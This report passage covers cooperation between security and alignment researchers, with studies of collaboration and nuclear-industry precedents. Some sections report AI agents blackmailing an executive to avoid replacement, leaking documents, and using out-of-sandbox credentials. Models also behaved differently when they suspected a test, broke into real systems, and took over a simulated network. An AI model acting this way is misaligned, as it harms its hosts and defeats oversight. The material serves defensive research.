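The burden depends on how many jobs need the strictest tier, which is partly a research question. An alignment researcher who only reads a model's answers doesn't need the weights, but someone who studies its internal workings does. RAND noted that most uses don't require full access to copy the weights, so companies could offer interfaces that let researchers work with the weights without being able to copy them. Designing these interfaces takes both security and alignment researchers, and each one that works reduces the number of people to vet.

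Developers also need to control who can use a model, even where nobody can reach the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors at one of Anthropic's suppliers obtained a key to Mythos Preview and used the model outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights or customer data. Vetting Anthropic's own employees would not have prevented the incident.

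### Treating agents as insiders

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known attempt to apply insider-risk thinking to AI agents. It tested 16 models from several developers by giving each one control of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair as blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Blackmail practically disappeared when the scenario included neither the conflict of goals nor the threat of replacement. In a second scenario, many of the models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose goals they shared.

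These rates tell us little about how models behave in ordinary work, because the researchers put the secret in front of the model, closed off most other ways to avoid replacement and made the stakes obvious. The study did show that models could act like disloyal employees without an outsider directing them, and that telling them not to reduced the behaviour but didn't end it. An insider-risk team could use that result much as it uses a staged test of employees, to learn which situations lead to bad conduct.

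Those models are now old, and more recent tests come closer to what worries a security team. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic had tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. The rate for Opus 5.5 was 3.3%. These rates can't be compared directly with those in the blackmail study because the scenarios differ too much.

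Test results are hard to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In one version of the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it had stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% where it had stated that it was a test. Some of the recent improvement could therefore reflect models getting better at guessing when they are being tested. Records of what agents do on real tasks would help check the test results.

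Some insider controls, such as access that expires after each task, transfer to agents fairly easily. Background checks need a substitute, and the obvious one is a record of the model's training. In the experiment Anthropic described in August 2026, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked its own company's systems and other people's. Production models given the same simulations didn't misbehave to the same degree.

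Vetting that record can fail in familiar ways. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as broken goals or opportunities to cheat. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. A security team would recognise this as alert fatigue and know some ways to reduce it, and an alignment team could say which warnings matter most.

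Anthropic's definitions show why a company should classify AI agents by what they can access. Its February 2026 risk report defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process model weights. The company excluded this group from the threats its 2025 protections were meant to handle. An agent that helps run training has the same access, whatever its intentions. Anthropic now plans to keep central records of all critical AI development by January 2027 and to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's after-the-fact monitoring didn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

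### Intrusions by capable models

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models can attack without harming anyone. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that both OpenAI models took over the network unaided in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never done so. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, perhaps the price of an hour of a professional tester's time. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended range until April.

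The task was easier than a real attack because the models ran without safeguards, nobody defended the network, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A security researcher will want to know how the result changes when a defender notices the intrusion and starts cutting off access. Machine learning staff are better placed to find out how often the public versions, with their safeguards on, would comply with such requests. Assessing the risk requires both answers.

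Suppose attackers make N attempts in a year. Let s be the chance that the safeguards fail to stop a given attacker, q₁ the chance that an attack with the model's help succeeds and q₀ the chance that it succeeds without. Then

extra successful attacks = N × s × (q₁ − q₀)

If attackers make 1,000 attempts, a model raises their success rate from 2% to 10%, and safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, the model adds eight successful attacks. If the safeguards stop only half of the attackers, it adds 40. These numbers are invented, but alignment and machine learning researchers can estimate s, security researchers can estimate q₀, and the two groups have to work out q₁ together. The cyber range gives only an upper estimate of q₁, for a network that nobody is monitoring.

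The formula also holds N fixed, which is probably its worst fault. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, measures a model's contribution by the speed, scale and depth it adds to an attack. It finds that the danger from new exploits gets too much attention compared with attackers' ability to work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. A range that records only whether one network was breached would miss most of that. Security researchers who handle real attacks could help the institute add measures of time and volume.

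OpenAI had already rated Astra a "critical" cyber risk under its own safety framework, the first model to receive that rating, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported in September. The company restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions. When an action looks suspicious, OpenAI's apps may ask the user to review it, while a task sent through its developer interface stops. The institute says its results support the rating, but they can't show whether the restrictions work because the models ran without them.

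### Flaws found faster than people fix them

The same skill can help defenders. Kertai and Castro recount in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find flaws in important software before attackers do.

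Repairs have lagged far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. That means about 4% of the 5,083 flaws had a recorded fix. This snapshot is a poor guide to how many will eventually be fixed. Some reports may have been only days old, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Even so, several thousand flaws still needed work from people, many of them presumably volunteers.

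If the machine learning team measures its success by the number of flaws it finds, it will keep improving the search for flaws, which already works, instead of helping to fix them. Suppose a model reports 400 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 40. The backlog grows by 360 a month, and doubling the model's output makes it grow by 760. Each report also tells one more person about an unfixed flaw. Security researchers know which flaws attackers are likely to use and how maintainers like to receive reports, so they could rank the findings before anyone sends them. Machine learning researchers could have the model write and test repairs, and hold back minor findings until maintainers have time.

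Kertai and Castro want Congress to fund a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for using advanced models to find and reduce flaws in critical or widely used systems. Judging by the ledger, the money would do more good if it paid for repairs as well as searches.

### Agents that act against their host

AI control researchers borrow adversarial testing from security to check whether safeguards would hold against a misaligned model. They need alignment research to judge what such a model might try.

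Three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 show what happens without a clear division of work. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told there was no connection.

Anthropic attributes the incidents to one failure of operational security and two alignment failures. The security failure was relying on the test environment's configuration as the only layer of protection, when nobody had reliably checked it. The alignment failures were that the models seem to have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to do harm to solve a narrow task. The company calls these findings preliminary and hasn't established how far the models understood where they were.

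In April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. But the effort focused on the company's own systems and, as Anthropic acknowledges, overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. An evaluation is research that runs on somebody's network, so researchers can easily regard its isolation as a security matter, while security staff regard the whole evaluation as research.

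One of the new rules for evaluators, which depends on both security and alignment knowledge, is to tell a model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence turns out to be false, the model has a reason to doubt that anything it finds is real. An alignment researcher can see this problem in a sentence that looks to a security engineer like a harmless description of the set-up. Evaluators must also verify the isolation before every test and confirm that the task has a solution, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.

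After its own models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed workloads individually before letting them resume and began separating the riskier ones from the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Isolation protects the host whatever the model's goals, so security staff can start on it immediately. Someone still has to decide which workloads are risky, based on how the model has behaved.

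The incidents also changed a risk estimate that alignment researchers would normally make. The Next Web reports that in August Anthropic raised its published rating of the risk from misaligned models, citing the recent disclosures. The company attributed the change to uncertainty and thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". Security teams also trust their earlier assurances a little less after a break-in, until they know what went wrong.

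## Forming mixed research teams

Any such division of work depends on people from the two fields agreeing to work together. Researchers have studied how such collaborations form among doctors, chemists and astronomers, in one case through a randomised experiment. No comparable study covers security and alignment researchers, so organisers have to draw on these studies.

### A randomised test of meetings

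In early 2012, Harvard offered up to $800,000 for projects that would apply advanced medical imaging to unsolved clinical problems. Expertise in this area was also split between imaging specialists, who understood the scanners, and clinicians, who understood the diseases. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used the competition to test whether a short meeting changes who applies for funding together.

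Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events. The researchers randomly assigned the 402 participants to 12 rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find each other. Applications were due five weeks later.

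Nineteen of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room applied together, compared with 33 of the 19,962 pairs who had attended on the same night but in different rooms. Boudreau and colleagues report a 75% increase, from 0.16% to 0.28% of pairs, although the raw counts give 71%. At the rate for separate rooms, about 11 of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so the effect is about eight extra pairs.

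The estimate is very uncertain because there are so few pairs. A footnote gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, but the main table reports a difference of 0.12 percentage points with a standard error of 0.07, which implies a wider interval that just includes zero.

For an organiser, the most useful result is which pairs the meetings affected. The paper reports the share of each group that worked in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology, and the share that combined an imaging specialist with a clinician. These shares are enough to calculate the counts.

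| Pairs | Applied together after sharing a room | Applied together from different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |
| One imaging specialist and one clinician | 9 of about 3,300 (0.27%) | 16 of about 9,760 (0.16%) |

Meeting made no difference to pairs from different clinical areas, but it seems to have helped pairs who worked on the same diseases. Pairs with different skills gained about as much as other pairs. For security and alignment researchers, this suggests building a workshop around one shared threat, such as agents that act against their host, and inviting people from both fields who already work on it. A general event on "AI and security" would mostly bring together people who work on different problems.

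The pattern could still be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues tested ten ways the effect might differ between pairs, and only the difference by clinical area was statistically significant. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, at least one of the ten would pass the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time.

The experiment also gives a rough estimate of the time needed to produce each additional funded collaboration. The 402 participants spent about 600 hours in the rooms, or 75 hours for each extra pair. There were about 175 applications for 15 pilot grants. If the extra pairs did as well as the other applicants, each additional funded collaboration took nearly 900 hours of researchers' time, or about half a working year. Reviewers scored applications from pairs who had shared a room no higher than the others.

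### Small groups and assigned conversations

Meeting seems to have a much larger effect at the Scialog conferences, which the nonprofit Research Corporation for Science Advancement runs for early-career scientists. About 50 of them spend three days in discussions with some older colleagues, and on the last day they form teams of two to four and apply for funding. Software assigns participants to discussions to mix methods and disciplines.

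*Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) analysed four of these conferences, with 254 participants and 4,897 possible pairs. Pairs who ended up on the same team had spent 63% more effective time together than other pairs, where effective time is session length adjusted for group size. Among pairs who hadn't known each other before, about one in eight of those who shared one small session of three or four people teamed up (odds of 0.15), compared with about one in 60 of those who could have shared a session but didn't (odds of 0.017).

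The assignments weren't random, so Zajdela and colleagues needed another way to test whether conversations led people to team up. For one conference, they recovered 2,500 alternative schedules that the software had rated as good or nearly as good as the one the organisers chose. If conversations had no effect, the people who teamed up should have had about as much time together under the alternatives as under the real schedule. The real schedule gave them more time together than over 99% of the alternatives did, and the few exceptions had the same small groups as the real schedule. This is strong evidence that conversations had an effect, though weaker than random assignment would provide, because the organisers chose among the top schedules for their own reasons.

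The same researchers built a mathematical model of how a collaboration forms. Let P be the chance that two people will team up, and i the intensity of their contact at a given moment, from 0 (none) to 1 (the most possible). In the simplest version,

dP/dt = S × i × (1 − P) − W × P × (1 − i)

S is the rate at which contact strengthens the link, and W is the rate at which the link weakens without it. This version is flawed because two people who stop talking eventually forget each other completely, so Zajdela and colleagues added a threshold. A conversation that is intense enough for long enough gives the pair a lasting memory of each other, while the effect of weaker contact fades. The new version outperformed seven other models.

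The threshold matters when planning a workshop. If each pair's time is calculated as the length of the session divided by the number of people in it, 90 minutes among 12 people and 30 minutes among four both give 7.5 minutes. But if the threshold is real, the session with four people is more likely to have a lasting effect.

Many projects on the four threats need three kinds of people, for example a security engineer, an alignment researcher and somebody who trains models. Zajdela and Landry (2026), in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, studied teams of three at the same four conferences. Half an hour of conversation among just the three people multiplied their odds of forming a team by 22. The same amount of contact within each pair separately multiplied the odds by about 13, and contact between only two of the three multiplied them by 2.4.

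These multiples apply to a very low baseline. In the fitted model, a trio with no contact has about one chance in 20,000 of becoming a team, and half an hour together raises that to about one in 900. Only 52 of nearly 114,000 possible trios became teams. Zajdela and Landry don't present the result as proof of causation, but it is still a reason to put all three specialists in one conversation instead of introducing them in pairs.

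The Scialog figures are probably better evidence about steering collaborations than about creating them. People attend these conferences to form teams, and each participant joined between 1.3 and 1.6 teams on average, so someone who teams up with a person from their small group has less time for anyone else. At Harvard, applicants were free to bring partners from outside, and two-thirds of the applications named only one person who had attended. This may explain part of the gap between Scialog's ninefold effect and Harvard's, which was less than double. An organiser who already has willing participants can use assigned small groups to keep them from all teaming up within their own field.

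Neither set of events shows that the new teams did better science. At the Scialogs, the time team members had spent together had no significant effect on whether their proposal won funding.

### What crossing fields costs a researcher

A researcher who accepts an invitation to such an event may reasonably ask how mixed work will affect their career. In *Prominent but Less Productive*, a draft of a paper published in 2017, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) studied almost 900 scientists at American research centres with ties to industry, and about 32,000 of their articles. They used the journals each article cited to measure how far it crossed disciplines, giving more weight to combinations of distant fields.

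A scientist at the 80th percentile on this measure published 24 articles, compared with 26 for one at the 20th percentile. With the number of articles held constant, the scientist at the 80th percentile collected 297 citations instead of 253. When Leahey and colleagues also counted the citations lost by publishing fewer articles, the total effect on citations was slightly negative. Mixed work was also riskier, with more articles that did very well and more that hardly anyone cited.

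The delay seems to come from doing the work rather than from peer review. Leahey and colleagues compared review times for 711 articles in two journals and found that the more interdisciplinary articles didn't take longer to review. *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017), a summary of the published version, also identifies the early stage, when researchers plan, coordinate and carry out the project, as the largest hurdle. Extra time at the start would therefore help a mixed team more than a sympathetic journal editor would.

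Other results in the draft suggest ways to reduce the loss of output. Scientists who kept working with the same partners lost less, so a funder may get more from a second project by an existing team than from a first project by a new one. Scientists who wrote for several fields, but kept each article within one field, published more than average. A mixed team could likewise publish its defence at a security conference and its measurements of the model at a machine learning conference, in addition to a joint paper.

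Citing many disciplines reduced researchers' output only when the disciplines were very different, such as chemical engineering and anthropology. Security and alignment research both draw mainly on computer science, so someone who combines them should lose relatively little output.

Much the same applies to grants. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, the study behind the Paris Peace Forum's warning about mixed proposals, examined all 18,476 applications to Australia's main scheme for basic research over five years. They scored each application from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mixture of very distant fields. If d is that score, the fitted chance of success is

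1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

The formula gives a success rate of 20.5% for a single-field proposal and 14.7% for the most mixed, or about five and seven applications for each grant. A joint project in security and alignment may be closer to a score of 0.25, which gives 18.9%.

Mixed proposals still had a lower success rate after Bromham and colleagues accounted for the main research field, the type of university and the number of lead researchers. They could not tell whether reviewers treated mixed proposals unfairly or whether the proposals were weaker on average. Having more lead researchers slightly raised a proposal's chances, so the lower success rate was linked to mixing subjects rather than to working in a team.

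### Distance between organisations

Working for different employers may separate security and alignment researchers more than their disciplines do. A security researcher might work at a bank or a specialist security firm, and an alignment researcher at a nonprofit or an AI company. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler compared these two kinds of separation in a 2005 study of 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. NESCent, an American research centre for evolutionary biology, summarises the study in its reading list *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*.

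Project teams whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as other teams, but those whose leaders came from more universities reported fewer and coordinated their work less well. Bringing the researchers together in person reduced the problem only slightly.

In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, Cummings and Kiesler (2007) repeated the comparison with 491 projects. Researchers did less to coordinate when more universities took part, and this statistically explained the poorer outcomes of those projects. Two activities within a team's control were particularly associated with success: dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between the lead researchers. The projects weren't assigned to universities at random, though, so harder problems may have attracted more universities.

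The finding about disciplines seems to contradict the loss of output that Leahey and colleagues measured. *Interdisciplinary collaboration from diverse science teams can produce significant outcomes* cites a similar conflict in earlier work, where one study linked a mixture of disciplines to more publications and another to fewer. Leahey and colleagues counted articles, whereas Cummings and Kiesler asked about a wider range of results, including new tools and the training of students. This difference probably explains part of the contradiction between their findings. A team that spends a year building a tool for monitoring agents could look unproductive if only articles count, but successful if tools count too.

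Selection may explain some of the rest, because Cummings and Kiesler studied only projects that had already received funding. If reviewers demand more of mixed proposals, which would be consistent with the Australian figures, the mixed projects that get funded are better than average, and their quality could hide the extra difficulty of working across disciplines.

Working across organisations could be harder for an AI security project than it was for universities, which can usually share their data with each other. Two AI companies may have to agree on who can see a training log before anyone can study it. An organiser who can choose should probably form a team from two fields within one organisation rather than a single-field team that spans two organisations. If the project needs several organisations, someone should be paid to coordinate them.

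### One practitioner's view of why colleagues stay away

All of this requires people from both fields to take part. In 2026, a security practitioner who had worked in machine learning and for a national cyber agency wrote about why security colleagues mostly ignore AI safety.

The first reason was fatigue after more than a decade of vendors pitching "revolutionary" AI products, many of which did little. Some security staff now doubt reports of what the latest models can do. The second reason was that the two groups read and watch different things. A security engineer who wants to know about AI risk will look at security blogs and video channels or go to a local BSides security conference, and is unlikely to come across LessWrong.

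The third obstacle was employers, who decide what training to pay for and worry about ransomware, privacy and compliance. The last was the lack of a career path. Even a security engineer who becomes convinced that advanced AI is dangerous may not find an obvious job to apply for.

This account is weak evidence. The author sells a course in AI security, and many of the practitioners the author meets have paid for it. The author reports that participants typically become alarmed about AI safety after training and then attacking their own model, but gives no figures, and people who have just enjoyed a course are not a neutral sample. An online forum also automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-generated text.

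One practitioner's essay is limited evidence, but the suggestions that follow from it are easy to try. An alignment group could hold its next workshop alongside a security conference, describe the problem in terms of access and attackers, and name a specific job or project that participants could move on to. It could also ask the people who declined why they did, since twenty short answers would be more informative than the essay.

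### Choosing a format

The main options differ mostly in how much time they take from each person.

| Format | Time from each participant | When it suits | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Hours to days | People already work on the same threat but haven't met | One randomised experiment and several observational studies |
| Course | Weeks | People lack the basics of the other field | Little on what participants do later |
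| Fellowship | Months | A newcomer has a specific project and a mentor | Individual examples |
| Secondment | Months | The work needs access to another organisation's systems | Indirect, from studies of projects across universities |
| One person with both skills | Years | The problem can't easily be split | Career studies and interviews |

The AI Security Forum is an example of the first format. The practitioner recalled attending one in 2023 and seeing more than a handful of AI security specialists in one room for the first time. A meeting like this is most likely to lead to projects if it offers funding at the end. The National Academies' *Collaborations of Consequence* (2018), a history of a 15-year American programme of interdisciplinary conferences, credits small grants with allowing participants to "turn conversations into projects". That is the programme's own assessment, but the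 Harvard and Scialog events also ended with a chance to apply for funding, so their results may not carry over to a workshop without one.

The AI Security Bootcamp is a community-run course that people can take without asking an employer to pay. Courses can mix people from different fields well while they last. *A breeding pool of ideas*, a study of the Complex Systems Summer School, found that project groups of two or more typically included at least two disciplines. There seem to be no public figures on how many participants in the bootcamp or the forum later worked with someone from the other field. Attendance and satisfaction are easy to report, but they don't measure later collaboration.

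Fellowships have produced work that both communities can use, such as Rinberg's research on compressing a model's answers. But programmes choose fellows who are already promising, so a good paper doesn't show what the fellowship added. The most relevant number would be how many fellows with a security background were still working on alignment problems two years later.

A secondment, in which someone keeps their job but works in another team for a time, deals most directly with distance between organisations. A security engineer who spends six months inside an alignment group doesn't need a data-sharing agreement for every log file, and can learn to discuss alignment well without having to practise it. One extra funded collaboration at Harvard also took roughly six months of researchers' time, so a secondment is a reasonable alternative to a large workshop if the organiser already knows which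 two teams should work together.

Researchers who move to another team can still miss areas that need checking, as Anthropic found when its reassigned engineers overlooked the evaluations run by others. A secondment agreement could list the areas that each team believes the other is covering, and ask the seconded researcher to check those first.

The remaining option is one person who knows both fields. They don't have to coordinate with a partner, which should help with problems like interpreting an agent's odd behaviour on a network. But the training is slow. Leahey and colleagues quote scholars who had formally studied a second field after getting tenure in their first, and even they said that combining the two took longer. One called it "a bit of a stretch of the brain". A team built around one such expert also has a serious problem if that person leaves, which is fairly likely when AI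 companies are competing for the same skills. Training several people to a moderate level in the second field seems safer than depending on one who has mastered both.

Whatever its format, the team needs rules for working together. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) recommends that teams write a charter, develop a shared language and hold regular debriefs on what went well and badly. Its committee warns that research on science teams is limited and that much of its advice comes from studies of teams in general. For security and alignment researchers, a charter might settle who may publish what, since a security engineer may expect coordinated disclosure while an alignment researcher may expect to post the result next week.

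The National Academies also want universities to count work in mixed teams towards promotion, and funders to pay for travel, team-building and training. University promotion rules matter less for the many security and alignment researchers who work elsewhere. Their employers could treat a secondment as normal career progress, so that researchers who take one don't fall behind their colleagues in promotion.

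The same committee says funders should require an evaluation plan from every team they support. Programmes with more good applicants than places could go further by offering some places by lottery and comparing the winners with those who missed out. Suppose 25% of the winners start a joint project within a year, compared with 10% of those who missed out. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need about 100 people in each group. A bootcamp with 25 places would have to combine four intakes and keep in touch with the people it turned away.

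## Institutions that closed earlier expertise gaps

A mixed team usually breaks up when its project ends, and much of what its members have learned about each other's work leaves with them. Some industries needed separate groups of experts to keep cooperating for decades, so they created permanent bodies, laws or conferences. Most did so only after a disaster or a public embarrassment.

### Safety and security at nuclear plants

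Nuclear power is the closest precedent for security and alignment because two professions protect the same plant, one from accidents and the other from attacks. Safety engineers plan for earthquakes, burst pipes and operators' mistakes. Security staff, who often come from the police or the military, plan for theft and sabotage.

The two professions also reason differently. Engineers can often estimate how frequently a pump fails, but nobody can reliably estimate how often terrorists will attack. According to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, a plant's operator works out a "design basis accident" that the plant must survive. The government specifies a "design basis threat", an attacker with a stated number of people, weapons and helpers inside the plant.

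Each profession got its international rules after a different shock. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 led governments to agree on two safety conventions in less than a year and two more in the 1990s. Early security rules mainly addressed the theft of material for a bomb. Governments paid much more attention to sabotage after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2006 the IAEA started a separate series of security guidance.

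At a nuclear plant, protection against either accidents or attacks can make the other danger worse. The IAEA's *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), by the agency's safety advisers, describes barriers that would delay both attackers and the fire brigade. Guards' firing positions could also put vital equipment in the line of fire. But many measures help with both dangers. A thick containment building holds in radiation and is hard for attackers to breach, and if a plant has backup safety systems, a saboteur has to destroy several targets.

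AI companies could face a similar conflict. An emergency stop that any researcher can use would help if an agent misbehaved, but an intruder could use it to halt the company's work.

Nuclear safety engineers share the details of accidents so that other plants can avoid similar ones, while nuclear security staff tell as few people as possible how they protect a site. An analysis of how a series of failures could damage a reactor helps engineers prevent that damage, but could also help a saboteur cause it. The IAEA's advisers wanted managers to keep most safety information open and most security information secret, with exceptions for both. An AI company must likewise decide whether to share a study of weaknesses in its monitoring of agents.

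The advisers also recommended one chain of command at each plant for both safety and security, joint exercises, and either a single regulator or a formal way for two regulators to consult each other. If a conflict remained, they said, staff should choose the option with the lowest overall risk to the public.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already made one kind of cooperation compulsory. Under its *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors*, operators must assess how a planned change could harm safety or security before they make it. The rule came with the NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which made permanent many of the orders the commission had issued after September 2001. An AI company could adopt a similar rule on its own. Security staff would check changes to how researchers monitor an agent, and alignment researchers would check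 changes to the agent's network access.

In 2017 the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) asked safety and security experts to review existing rules and past incidents together. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) lists the 13 areas where they found that the two fields affect each other, including staff training, computer systems and escape routes. Some of the advice lacks detail. For example, a fire exit has to let people out quickly, while security staff want to control every door, and the experts say only that plants should find solutions that achieve both aims.

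Their most useful idea is to treat an emergency as "cause agnostic", so responders assume neither an accident nor an attack until they have confirmed the cause. Under this rule, the engineers in the ROME case might have checked the training logs sooner.

At nuclear plants, safety engineers identify the equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and security staff then put extra barriers around the "vital areas" that contain it. Neither group has to master the other's subject. Alignment researchers could likewise tell security staff which training data, instructions and monitoring systems would do the most damage if somebody altered them.

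Bringing the two systems together has been slow. In 2009 a joint task force outlined a long-term plan to merge the IAEA's safety standards with its security guidance, but the IAEA's advisers reported in 2023 that this still hadn't happened. Five committees and a commission worked on safety standards, one committee worked on security guidance, and the advisers were still asking for a common glossary. Their report was the first that the safety and security advisers had issued together, according to the IAEA's *New Publication*. The advisers think separate cultures were useful while security was still being established, but they now want an integrated culture.

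Participants in a 2021 workshop held by the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) blamed some of the delay on narrow specialisation, different priorities, and too little joint planning and training (WINS, *Managing Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interfaces at Nuclear Facilities*, 2021). Senior managers put safety first. A note on sabotage prevention reads "lots of talk, not a lot of action". Secrecy slowed communication, and participants wanted security staff to explain more openly why certain information needs protection.

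These are the opinions of people who chose to attend, and the slides don't show how many held each view. Still, participants were right to ask whether a low incident rate shows that operators manage these conflicts well, since it may only show that emergencies are rare.

The comparison with AI has limits. Nuclear engineers can leave most adversarial reasoning to security staff because a reactor has no goals and doesn't look for a way around a safety rule. Alignment researchers can't do the same, since an AI system may look for one. Nuclear plants also change slowly enough that the industry could tolerate a fourteen-year delay in merging standards, while an AI company may replace its main model several times in one year.

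### Utilities that inspect each other

In 1977, a valve stuck open at a reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The lesson never reached the staff at Three Mile Island, a similar plant in Pennsylvania run by another company. They faced much the same fault in 1979, and their reactor partially melted down. After the accident, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect every plant. In *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis*, INPO's Zack Pate quotes the presidential commission on the accident, which concluded that following government rules was not enough to guarantee safety.

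The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, includes INPO's own account of its work. INPO's 22 members provide most of its budget of about $110 million, or roughly $5 million each. It has about 375 staff, and about a third of the technical staff are on loan, typically for 18 to 24 months. INPO also expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

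A team visits each plant about every two years. For a full review, 18 to 25 experts watch people at work, put operating crews through simulated emergencies and examine areas such as maintenance, training and fire protection. The plant gets an overall score, and the utility's chief executive hears the results in person.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants and can fine their owners, as the GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in 1991. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on pressure from other members. If a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can approach the utility's chief executive and then its board, and INPO can eventually suspend the utility's membership. The utilities' shared insurer also sees INPO's review reports, so a poor review can raise premiums. The reports are otherwise confidential, which encourages staff to speak frankly.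 If a reviewer finds a breach of federal rules, INPO makes sure the NRC hears about it.

INPO didn't start with this much authority. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened it. After Chernobyl, operators worldwide set up a similar association (American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, 2026).

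The US nuclear industry's record under the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) looks good. The typical plant can now produce over 93% of its maximum output, and the country has had no accident comparable to the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at one plant would hurt them all.

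INPO's contribution to this is harder to determine. The regulator and the plants' owners also changed their practices after 1979, and every US nuclear utility belongs to INPO, leaving no outside group for comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

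Intrusive reviews can still miss safety problems. As the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017) recounts, problems built up for years at the Millstone plant in Connecticut because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. The NRC fined the owner, Northeast Utilities, $2.1 million, then a record, and the repairs and lost income nearly bankrupted the company. An early briefing in the NRC's records lists the company's chairman among INPO's directors, so early commitment at the top didn't prevent the problem. Reviewers at an AI company would also depend on what employees felt safe telling them.

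AI companies share only some of the conditions that helped INPO. Most utilities had a local monopoly when they founded it, so they lost little by showing each other their methods. AI companies compete on the knowledge that visiting reviewers would see. Safe operation also saved utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. An AI company, however, may earn more by releasing a model early. It is also less clear that one AI company's failure hurts the others. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI, but its competitors could keep selling.

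Money would be a smaller obstacle. INPO spends more in a year than the Hewlett Foundation's new cybersecurity programme will spend in five, but a few large AI companies could easily afford that much.

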